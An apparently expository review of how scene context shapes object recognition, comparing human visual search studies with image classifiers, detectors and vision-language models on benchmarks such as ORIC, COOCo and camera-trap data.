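People missed giant objects more often than normal ones even when they had a second to view the scene and looked directly at the object. On trials where their gaze came within two degrees of the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones.

We can't tell from these figures whether people missed the giant toothbrush or saw it but didn't accept it as a toothbrush. Eckstein and colleagues used the same false-alarm rate for both values of d′, because the normal and giant-toothbrush scenes look identical without the toothbrush. A reluctance to say "yes" can therefore look like lower sensitivity, as with the pooled false alarms of Biederman and colleagues. Measuring separate false-alarm rates would require scenes with other giant objects that resemble the target.

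The researchers also tested three neural networks that were among the best object detectors of the time: Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO. They used 12 of the original scenes and 31 new ones. The detectors' scores for an object did not fall when it was too large for the scene.

However, the detectors could mistake an object for something of a very different size. Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was about five times the size of the hand. Another 60 people, who had one second to look at each picture, rarely made errors like this.

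Eckstein and colleagues therefore argue that missing giant objects is a by-product of a useful strategy. People favour things of a plausible size, which lets them quickly dismiss objects that merely resemble the target. This causes few mistakes in ordinary life, where giant objects are rare. People could also adjust. They missed giant objects more often than normal ones through most of the experiment, but the gap shrank in the last of five blocks of trials, after they had seen several giant objects.

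This explanation is plausible and fits how a contextual prior works, since a prior against giant toothbrushes is accurate in the world but wrong in an experiment full of them. However, Eckstein and colleagues did not test whether the people who missed the most giant targets were also the best at dismissing lookalikes, which would link the two effects. They also chose the lookalikes because Faster R-CNN had misidentified them, so the examples don't show how often detectors make this mistake.

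### The gorilla in the lung scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. When the researchers later showed the radiologists the image and asked if anything was unusual, all 24 saw the gorilla.

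Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. The radiologists needed no new evidence to notice the object once the question changed.

The gorilla experiment does not show that radiologists missed the gorilla because it was out of place, since it did not include an equally visible object that belongs in a chest scan. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, found five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology. In these studies, radiologists also missed medically important objects they were not expecting, such as a large breast mass. A breast mass is a plausible finding in a chest scan, so searching for something else seems to be enough to cause a miss.

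### Targets that rarely appear

People are also more likely to miss something they are looking for if it seldom appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered displays for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, which could explain some of this gap.

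Professionals miss many rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% in radiology and 95% in baggage screening. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because they don't include miss rates for the same targets when they appear more often.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether people become less able to see rare targets or less willing to report them. People required more evidence before reporting a rare target, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

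A shift in this direction follows from Bayes' rule if every error counts equally. Suppose a searcher has a d′ of 2.5, and half of 10,000 bags contain a weapon. The threshold with the fewest errors misses 11% of the weapons and raises a false alarm on 11% of the harmless bags. If only 100 of the bags contain a weapon, keeping that threshold would produce about 11 misses and 1,045 false alarms. The threshold with the fewest errors would now produce about 10 false alarms but miss 72 of the 100 weapons. By this standard, people who miss 30% of rare targets may not be cautious enough about saying "yes". In baggage screening, however, the two kinds of error do not count equally.

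People seem to learn the low rate from experience. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when researchers told participants after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that "no" was correct. In one series of seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, only one increased detection. That attempt interrupted the search with short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then found more rare targets but also made more false alarms, as they would if they had become more willing to say "yes".

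Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help in that series, although Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a delay reduced the shift. Extra time helps only if people spend it searching. Eye-tracking studies have found that people often miss rare targets because they never look at them. When people do look at a rare target, they are more likely to reject it than if such targets were common.

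In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's attention also drifts. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the search or about something else. Mind wandering predicted misses so well that adding the target's rarity to the statistical model barely improved its predictions, while leaving out mind wandering made them much worse.

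Dewis and colleagues attribute most of the low-prevalence effect to mind wandering, but their evidence for this is correlational because they controlled how often the T appeared but not when people's minds wandered. They also gave no feedback on accuracy, and the effect tends to be smaller without it. Mind wandering may therefore explain less of the effect when people learn after every trial that "no" was correct. Still, the result helps explain why people so often miss an unexpected object even when they have time and look directly at it. They also have to be attending to the search, and the task has to give them a reason to report what they see.

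## What image classifiers and detectors learn from backgrounds

People build up their expectations about scenes over years of looking at the world. An image classifier gets its expectations from labelled photographs.

### How training rewards a background

For each photograph, a classifier computes a score for every label on its list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then calculates a penalty, called the loss:

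loss = −log(probability of the correct label)

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, and grows as that probability falls. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would change the loss. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many photographs.

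The loss formula contains a label and a probability, but not the object's location. If most cows in the photographs stand on grass, linking green texture to "cow" lowers the loss, just as linking horns to "cow" does. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation between images and labels can improve a model's score if it also holds in the test images. Researchers call a feature like the grass a shortcut.

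An invented example shows how strongly the background can influence a network. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels. The animal's visible shape indicates the right label in 90% of the photographs, and the ground (grass for cows, sand for camels) does so in 95%, independently of the shape. A network that uses only the shape gets 90% right, with an average loss of 0.33 at best. A network that uses both gets 95% right and can reduce the loss to 0.12, so training favours it. But this network relies on the ground whenever the two cues conflict, so it labels every cow on sand a camel. In a new collection where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often, it would be right only half the time, while the network that used only the shape would still get 90%.

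Clear pictures of the animal do little to correct this reliance on the background. In training, each photograph pushes up the score of its correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. A photograph at 99% therefore pushes a fiftieth as hard as one at 50%. Once the network recognises the clearly visible cows, most of the remaining push comes from photographs of small, blurred or partly hidden ones, for which the grass is often the better clue.

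*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the result with a commercial labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

### How much a background gives away

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) measured how well a network can identify an object from its background alone. They blacked out the box around each object in images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They then trained AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, on 289,031 of these backgrounds. It identified the missing object correctly 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

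To compare the network with people, they merged the 1,000 categories into 127 and asked volunteers who knew the categories to label 256 images, with about two minutes for each. These are the percentages of correct first guesses:

| What was visible | AlexNet | People |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 41.7% | 18.4% |
| Object only | 75.3% | 81.3% |

The network's advantage on backgrounds comes partly from having trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures with the objects blacked out. An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs named only 3.8% of the missing objects in the 1,000-category version. The black boxes also revealed each object's size and proportions. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn a lot about objects from their backgrounds, but not how much an ordinary network relies on that information.

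Backgrounds also reduced the accuracy of a network trained only on objects. The AlexNet trained on cropped objects classified 60.8% of other cropped objects correctly, but only 33.4% of whole photographs. Its training had never required it to separate an object from its surroundings.

Xiao and colleagues tested networks that had trained on ordinary photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. To make pictures with no object, they covered it with a strip of the background instead of a black box. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier:

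| Test picture | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two versions are almost equally accurate on the original photographs, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them. But changing the category of the background lowered the accuracy of the first by 6.0 percentage points and the second by 14.3. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training with finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on sixteen times as much data had no noticeable effect.

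The worst backgrounds also mislead networks more often than random ones do. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's category instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph made a network label about half of the non-insect objects as insects. But such backgrounds were unusual. In the original photographs, the background seldom caused a mistake, and the network needed it to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly.

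### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Researchers can also test the effect of backgrounds with unedited photos from wildlife cameras. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and it takes pictures when something warm or moving passes. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations.

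The classifier mislabelled 19% of the animals at its training locations and 41% at new ones, although the new locations were in the same region and had a similar mix of the same kinds of animals. More pictures from the training locations would have helped little. In a separate test on cropped animals, using all of the images from each training location instead of half raised accuracy at new locations from 83.0% to 83.4%.

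Cropping the pictures to the animals halved the gap in error rates between familiar and new locations, from 22 points to 11, but did not remove it. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on cropped animals, errors fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. A crop keeps the camera's lighting and some of the vegetation, and animals may pass a new camera at unfamiliar distances and angles. The gap therefore reflects the classifier's dependence on the whole location, not only its background.

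Performance dropped less for detectors trained to find the animals. Their average precision, which reflects both misses and false alarms, fell from about 77% to 71%. When the researchers counted only the most confident detection in each burst of pictures, average precision was about 85% at both kinds of location.

These photographs remain a standard test, and *WildIng* (2026), a model for recognising wildlife in new regions, uses them. But they test how models handle animals in unfamiliar places more than in unlikely ones. A coyote is as normal in a new patch of desert as in the old one, so a drop in accuracy there doesn't show how a model performs when the background is typical of a different animal.

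### Do pasted objects just look odd?

Researchers usually create pictures of out-of-place objects by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. This can leave sharp edges, mismatched lighting and implausible sizes, any of which could cause errors even in a network that had learned nothing about which objects appear in which scenes.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around in small steps. One of the best detectors of the time found the elephant in some positions, missed it in others and once called it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book that were in the room, and relabeled a chair as a couch.

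The same thing happened when the researchers copied an object to another place within its own photograph. A copied cow's foot was labeled a "remote" when it was near a television. The kind of object already belonged in the picture, so these errors can't come from a contextual prior against objects that don't fit the scene, even though the errors with elephants in living rooms seem to. Local context might explain them.

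Some of the disruption occurred because the pasted object covered original ones. Across 29 images, pasting an object substantially changed the detections of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. Excluding positions where the pasted object overlapped an original one reduced this to 4.5%.

In the same study, a detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Erasing everything outside the detector's box did not change the label. Also erasing the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat changed it to "cat", and then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog". Random noise contains no information about where cats live, so the detector was mixing nearby pixels into its description of the object, which is a different fault from expecting the wrong object in a scene.

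In a comparison by Xiao and colleagues, pasting objects onto new backgrounds from their own category lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by 13.9 points. Using backgrounds from random categories lowered it by a further 6.0. Pasting artefacts don't explain all of the first drop, because a new background of the same category may also suit the object less well than the original. Someone who compared only the original photographs with the random backgrounds would attribute all 19.9 points to mismatched context, when only 6.0 came from the change of category.

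In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a 3D simulator instead of cutting and pasting to create 15,773 pictures of household objects. They could lift a mug into the air, put a microwave in a bathroom or enlarge an object to up to four times its normal size, with consistent lighting and no cut edges. They showed the pictures to people for 200 milliseconds and to several networks. Both people and the researchers' own network, CRTNet, recognised objects less well in scenes with any of these changes, especially small ones. People did worse with small objects that floated in unlikely places than with the same kinds of objects on a blank background.

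Simulated rooms look different from the real photographs used to train the networks, so Bomatter and colleagues also used real photographs of unusual combinations, such as a dog riding a bicycle. CRTNet was only slightly less accurate on these than on ordinary photographs. Pasting therefore exaggerates a real effect of context. The most informative comparisons are between congruent and incongruent pictures that researchers made in the same way.

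### Do networks depend on context more than people?

In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, on pictures from two of the experiments in which people named objects in congruent and incongruent scenes. The network's first guess was right 27 percentage points less often in incongruent scenes than in congruent ones. For people, Jacob and colleagues cited drops of 14 points in Davenport and Potter's experiment and 13 in Munneke and colleagues'. They concluded that networks are more susceptible to context than people.

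The 13-point figure comes from the second experiment by Munneke and colleagues, which used new greyscale pictures. Their first experiment used Davenport and Potter's original pictures, and people's accuracy fell by 21 points. So the same pictures lowered accuracy by 14 points in one group of twelve people and by 21 points in another. If 21 points is the better estimate for those pictures, the network's drop is 6 points larger than people's, not 13.

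The network's figure is also uncertain. Jacob and colleagues could use only 40 objects, because the others had no matching ImageNet label. A drop of 27 points is about 11 objects, which gives a margin of error of at least 14 points in either direction. They acknowledged that the difference between people and the network is not straightforward to test for statistical significance. The congruence effect is more secure, because it also appeared in four other trained networks but not in an untrained one.

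A larger comparison uses pictures from Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*. They selected objects from 2,259 photographs and showed each one in its original surroundings, pasted into a congruent or incongruent photograph, or with everything outside its box removed. A frame marked the object's location, and people had 200 milliseconds to see the picture before typing a name. Bomatter and colleagues later tested four networks on the same pictures. These are the results for objects about four degrees wide, roughly two thumbs' width at arm's length:

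| | Original scene | Congruent scene | Incongruent scene | Object's box only | Drop from congruent to incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% | 62.0% | 27 points |
| CRTNet | 91.5% | 87.3% | 51.1% | 76.6% | 36 points |
| CATNet | 72.8% | 71.2% | 24.5% | 38.9% | 47 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.1% | 53.2% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 14 points |
| DenseNet | 67.1% | 62.3% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 7 points |

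CRTNet and CATNet, two networks designed to use the surrounding scene, lost more accuracy than people did in incongruent scenes. Faster R-CNN, a detector adapted for this task, lost less. It was also one of the detectors whose scores did not fall for giant objects in the experiment by Eckstein and colleagues. DenseNet, which received only the object's box with a few pixels of background around the edges, lost the least. So only some networks depend on context more than people do.

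Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the networks chose from 55 labels with no time limit, while people had a brief glimpse and could type any word. The pasting also affected people more. Moving an object to a congruent photograph lowered their accuracy by 13 points and CRTNet's by only 4.

### Networks built to match people

Zhang and colleagues ran ten experiments with people to find out which parts of a scene matter. The scene helped most when the object was small, making people almost five times as accurate with the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate with the largest. Moderate blurring of the scene did little harm. Cutting the scene into four pieces and shuffling them made no difference, but cutting it into 16 or 64 did. Textures that kept the scene's simple visual statistics but not its layout did not help.

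The researchers then built CATNet, a network meant to reproduce this behaviour. One part processes an enlarged crop of the object, another processes the whole picture, and the network combines the two over several steps. Although they trained it only on ordinary photographs, its accuracy varied across the conditions much as people's did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 in the seven main experiments.

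CRTNet adds a way to disregard the scene. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together, and estimates its confidence, p, in the first:

final prediction = p × (object only) + (1 − p) × (object and scene)

When p is close to 1, the scene has little influence. This should protect the network in incongruent scenes, but the table shows that it still lost 36 points. One likely reason is that it learned to set p by training on ordinary photographs, where relying on the scene rarely causes mistakes.

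In the simulated rooms, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89 across 12 conditions, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet. But a version of CRTNet that used only the object's crop also reached 0.89. Half of the conditions used small objects and half large ones, and size affects accuracy by itself. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a network uses scenes as people do.

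### Larger networks and newer ones

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, tested whether networks with more layers are better at separating objects from their surroundings. They placed objects from 27 categories on white, congruent and incongruent backgrounds. Forty people saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, then a mask, and chose a label. The researchers also tested seven ResNets with 6 to 152 layers.

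People did best on white backgrounds and worst on incongruent ones. All seven networks also did better on congruent backgrounds than on incongruent ones, but the difference was smaller in networks with more layers. The 6-layer network recognised objects better on congruent backgrounds than on white ones, so it was using the background as evidence for the label.

Adding visual noise to parts of the pictures supported this explanation. Noise over the object reduced accuracy only modestly when the background was congruent, because the networks could still use the background, but severely when it was incongruent. Noise over an incongruent background improved accuracy even though the object was still a pasted cutout, which is good evidence that the content of the background was causing errors.

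Seijdel and colleagues suggest that extra layers may serve some of the functions that feedback serves in the brain. A network with recurrent connections was also less affected by the background than one without them, but it had more layers too, so either the connections or the layers could explain the difference.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar trend across networks of different designs. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were better at predicting the category from the background alone, but lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. Better networks evidently learn more about both backgrounds and objects, and rely more on the objects when the two conflict.

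That trend has not eliminated the problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 pretrained networks on 953,862 pictures. They measured how much each inserted object differed from the one it replaced, rather than sorting pictures into congruent and incongruent. For example, they replaced the jacamar, a tropical bird, in one photograph with objects ranging from other birds to things with no resemblance to a bird.

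The researchers took the distances between categories from classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has a list of numbers for each category, and categories that the network treats as similar have similar lists. They averaged the distances from ten classifiers and ranked the other categories from nearest to furthest.

In all 35 networks, accuracy fell as the distance increased. The drop between the nearest and furthest objects ranged from 9 to 19 percentage points and averaged 14.5. The inserted objects were all cutouts, so pasting alone can't explain the difference. Controlling for position, size and how hard each object and background was to recognise reduced the average drop to 9.9 points. The strongest evidence that pasting artefacts don't produce the whole effect comes from a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, in which also controlling for abrupt changes in brightness and colour at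 the object's edges made almost no difference.

The distance may not match what people would call incongruent, and Bersch and colleagues did not compare it with human judgements. When they used distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of meanings, accuracy fell at first and then rose again. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling, more often in human surroundings than in natural ones. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

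They also looked inside a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines information from them to choose a label. As the distance grew, most of the additional errors were cases in which few patches showed any trace of the correct object. In other errors, many patches identified the object but the network chose another label. The correct label was among its top five in 98.7% of these cases. Some of the errors therefore resemble the blue banana that a VLM registered but called yellow, but more of them look like failures to detect the object at all.

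Each study used different pictures and categories, so it is hard to say how much the dependence on backgrounds has shrunk over time. Within the set of 35, the average drop was 17.2 points for six ResNet and EfficientNet models and 13.3 for 21 networks from other families, many of them newer. This is consistent with a modest improvement, but the groups differ in more than age. BEiT and ConvNeXt, two of the newer families, were best at naming a missing object from its background.

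The newest networks tested were published in 2023, so more recent ones, such as DINOv3, a 2025 model that learns from unlabelled images, may do better. The tests included CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text instead of a fixed list of labels. Many VLMs have used its image encoder. CLIP was among the worst at naming a missing object from its background, but it too became less accurate as objects and backgrounds became less related.

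## Vision-language models and objects in the wrong scene

Like classifiers, vision-language models learn from images which objects to expect in a scene. They also learn this from text, which mentions trains at stations far more often than trains in offices. ORIC, the benchmark in which GPT-5 missed the train in the office, tests models on cases where such expectations lead to the wrong answer.

### How ORIC chooses its questions

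Li and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They wrote 2,000 questions about whether a named object is in the picture. In half of the questions the object is present but unlikely, and in the other half it is absent but likely.

To find unlikely objects, the researchers split the labelled objects in a photograph into a larger half and a smaller half by area. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the photograph, and asked whether one of the smaller objects was also in it. If GPT-5 answered "no", the smaller object became a candidate for a question.

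One study used CLIP, which can score how well a phrase matches a picture, to find objects that were likely in a scene but absent from it. For each photograph, the researchers found the most similar other photograph in the collection, scored the names of the absent objects against that second photograph and kept the highest. In one example, "oven" scored highest, followed by "microwave" and "spoon". In a picture of a baseball field, GPT-5 correctly said there was no car but reported a sports ball that was not there.

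This method makes it hard to compare models. GPT-5 had to find objects that it had judged unlikely, and CLIP chose the absent objects, and many VLMs use its image encoder or a similar one. Comparing one model's answers to different kinds of question is safer.

### A large drop in the pilot, a smaller one in the full test

Li and colleagues first ran a pilot with 50 questions from POPE, an older test of object hallucination that also uses COCO photographs. They kept each photograph and the correct answer but asked about a different object. For example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat in a picture of a baseball field, and about a sheep instead of a truck in a picture of a cow in the countryside.

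The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over "yes" and "no". Random guessing would score about 50, and always giving the same answer would score 33. Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the altered ones.

A score near 60 means about 20 mistakes in 50 questions, whereas the same models had made at most two before. Chance can't explain a drop that large, even in such a small sample. But the researchers chose the new objects by hand, and some questions were harder for reasons unrelated to the scene; for example, a cow is harder to tell from a sheep than from a truck.

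The drop was much smaller in the full benchmark. GPT-5 scored 88.6 on POPE and 78.6 on ORIC, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 88.0 and 79.6. None of the 18 VLMs reached 80 on ORIC. The pilot exaggerated the drop because its original questions were easier than POPE as a whole and its altered ones were harder than ORIC as a whole.

GPT-5 found 70.9% of the unlikely objects that were present. The published table lists its rejection rate for likely objects that were absent as 88.6%, but the other figures in the row imply 86.6%. By either figure, it missed present objects more than twice as often as it reported absent ones.

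To find out how much the choice of objects mattered, Li and colleagues also asked about randomly chosen ones. The table includes Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an open-vocabulary detector:

| Model | Found, random objects | Found, unlikely objects | Rejected, random objects | Rejected, likely objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5% | 71.9% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% | 74.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% |
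| InternVL3-9B | 80.9% | 68.8% | 97.8% | 81.8% |
| Emu3 | 67.3% | 48.8% | 97.3% | 81.2% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 95.5% | 91.6% | 85.5% | 53.1% |

GPT-5 missed 18.5% of the random objects and 28.1% of the unlikely ones, so about two-thirds of its misses on unlikely objects would probably have happened regardless of the scene. Scene context had a proportionally larger effect on false alarms. GPT-5 made four times as many when the scene suggested the object, and Grounding DINO reported nearly half of the absent likely objects as present.

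Any observer who uses context will do worse on ORIC, even one who weighs it perfectly, so these drops don't show that the models overweight their priors. The invented viewers from earlier see equally well in every scene but say "yes" more readily when the object's name fits the scene. They say "yes" to 84% of congruent objects that are present and 16% of incongruent objects that are absent, so they would be 84% accurate on a test made of those two cases. ORIC instead uses incongruent objects that are present and congruent objects that are absent. The same viewers say "yes" to half of each, so they are only 50% accurate.

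### Object size, label errors and human accuracy

Every unlikely object in ORIC was among the smaller half of the objects in its photograph, so size could explain some of the misses. *InCue* (2026), a method for steering a VLM's attention, barely changes the answer when an object is extremely small, because the numbers that represent the image may have already lost the necessary detail.

Small objects made up 45% of the present objects in ORIC but 28% of those in POPE. Large ones made up 14% and 37%. Li and colleagues measured how many objects of each size the models found:

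| Model | POPE: small | POPE: medium | POPE: large | ORIC: small | ORIC: medium | ORIC: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.2% | 88.5% | 94.3% | 67.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0% | 89.7% | 96.4% | 70.0% | 77.7% | 85.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 63.6% | 77.6% | 86.5% |
| Emu3 | 68.2% | 81.0% | 94.2% | 38.7% | 56.6% | 72.0% |

All four models found a smaller share of the objects in ORIC than in POPE at every size. Weighting GPT-5's figures by the mix of sizes in each benchmark gives about 88% for POPE and 72% for ORIC. If POPE had ORIC's mix, its figure would fall to about 85%, so the mix of sizes accounts for roughly 3 points of the 16-point gap. However, the size bands are broad, so ORIC's objects may be smaller within each band. They may also be partly hidden more often.

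Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in COCO's labels. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the photographs in POPE, which noticeably changed the ranking of models. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for deciding where a VLM should look, used the new labels to recheck 234 of its system's single-view answers that POPE had counted as wrong. Of these, 137 were right and another 41 concerned ambiguous questions.

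ORIC could be especially vulnerable to label errors. For its questions about absent objects, CLIP picks unlabelled objects that would suit the scene, such as a spoon in a kitchen, and these may well be in the photograph. But when Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand, they found faults in only 2%. People also relabelled 200 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.6 against the new labels, close to its 79.6 on the full benchmark. Label errors therefore probably explain little of the result.

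The hand check also showed that the incongruity was often mild. The researchers rated it strong in 169 of the 300 questions and borderline in 125.

They argue that the overall scene misleads models more than particular neighbouring objects do, because about half of the persistent errors they classified involved the overall scene. But about half of the questions in their hand-checked sample also involved the overall scene, so the errors may reflect the mix of questions.

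People checked and relabelled ORIC's questions, but Li and colleagues did not report how accurately people answer them, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 misses more objects than a person would. *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior* (Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh, 2026) reports that VLMs can reproduce how people's recognition depends on context, but a VLM could show a similar pattern while making more or fewer errors than people do.

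### Replacing one object in a photograph

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) controlled for size and position by replacing an object with another of similar real-world size in the same place. They removed one object from each of 1,862 COCO photographs without people or animals, then used an image generator to insert a new object. For example, they could replace a laptop on an office desk with a large piece of ham. The resulting set has 18,395 images, including the originals and the versions with nothing inserted.

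The researchers also sorted the replacements into high, medium and low fit, using a model of word meanings to measure how closely each object's name was related to the type of scene.

Six VLMs then named the object at a given position. An answer counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to the label, so "SUV" was right for a car but "truck" was wrong. These are the approximate accuracies, averaged over the models:

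| Object | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 |
| New object of the same kind | 0.8 |
| Different object, high fit | 0.5 |
| Different object, medium or low fit | 0.4 |

The models named a newly generated laptop about as accurately as the original one, so the image generator does not explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy already fell from 0.8 to 0.5 for replacements that suited the scene, so incongruity doesn't explain most of the drop either. The originals belonged to a few common categories, while the replacements came from a much longer list of objects, so the replacements' names were probably harder for the models to produce.

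Poor fit explains at most the remaining 0.1, and even this is uncertain, because the low-fit and high-fit objects were different. Performance also did not fall steadily as fit decreased. On a second measure, which scored how well the name matched the object, four of the six models did about as well with low fit as with medium fit, or slightly better.

The researchers had also discarded images in which another VLM failed to detect the new object. This may have removed some of the hardest cases.

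Clearer evidence comes from changing the scene while leaving the object alone. Merlo and colleagues covered the surroundings with visual noise. A moderate amount improved accuracy for most objects, possibly because the object stood out better. With heavier noise, accuracy fell for objects that suited the scene but kept rising for those that fit it poorly, so hiding the context helped most when the object did not belong there.

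Heavier noise in the surroundings had little effect on the second measure, on which the average score was about 0.7. In the researchers' statistical model, it changed the predicted score by less than 0.01, lowering it for the original objects and raising it for those with low fit.

The scene mattered more when the object was hard to see. For objects that fit the scene poorly, noise over the object alone lowered the score by 0.047 more than noise over the whole picture did, so a misleading scene lowered the score more when it was left clear. For the original objects, the difference was only 0.015. When the noise over the object was heaviest, a clear scene helped the models name the original objects.

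This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a contextual prior should have the most influence when the local evidence is weakest. The experiment shows that the scene affects the models' answers, but it has no standard for how much the scene should affect them.

### Attention to objects that do not belong

When a language model writes a word, it gives a weight, called attention, to each part of its input, including the parts that represent the image. Merlo and colleagues measured attention in LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest of their six models, and compared the attention on the object with that on the rest of the picture.

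Objects that fit the scene poorly drew the most attention and the original objects drew the least, mainly in the model's middle layers. Objects generally drew more attention when the model named them correctly. But even among wrong answers, the objects that fit worst drew the most attention.

Generated objects could draw attention because they look artificial, and a generated laptop did draw slightly more than the original. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on VISIONS, a collection of 1,136 photographs of real indoor scenes. It includes photographs of each arrangement both with an object that belongs there and with one that does not, so no image generator was involved. Out-of-place objects again drew more attention.

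In both collections, attention fell as fit improved, reached its lowest point about two-thirds of the way up the scale in VISIONS and three-quarters of the way up in COOCo, then rose slightly. Merlo and colleagues compare this with an eye-tracking study in which people looked more at both highly expected and highly unexpected objects.

The model may therefore detect that an object is out of place without being able to name it, as a person may notice something odd beside the sink before recognising a shoe. Consistent with this, when the object was clearly visible, the model's wrong names were less related to the scene for objects with low fit than for objects with high fit, so it was not simply replacing the ham with something that belongs in an office.

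But attention weights show where a model takes information from, not how the model uses it. This model was also weak, naming only about 17% of the VISIONS objects correctly across the clean and noisy versions. Larger models may behave differently.

### What one object reveals about its scene

A model can detect that an object is out of place only if it has learned which objects and scenes go together. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) tests this knowledge by removing the scene and asking models to infer it from the object.

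One study tested two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, on 2,392 objects from Greene's hand-labelled photographs, each shown by itself on a grey background. The models had to choose which of eight types of scene each object came from. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. LLaVA was right 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%. Both were right about 85% of the time when any type of scene in which the object appears in the collection counted as correct.

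Objects found mostly in one type of scene were the strongest clues. Objects that appear in many photographs of a scene also helped, as did larger objects. The models have evidently learned something about how often objects and scenes occur together, which is the information a contextual prior needs.

LLaVA and InternVL could often infer the scene without identifying the object. When LLaVA named the object wrongly, it still chose the right scene 41.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% when it named the object correctly. For InternVL, the figures were 31.0% and 60.4%. An object that a model fails to recognise may therefore still affect what the model predicts about the rest of the picture.

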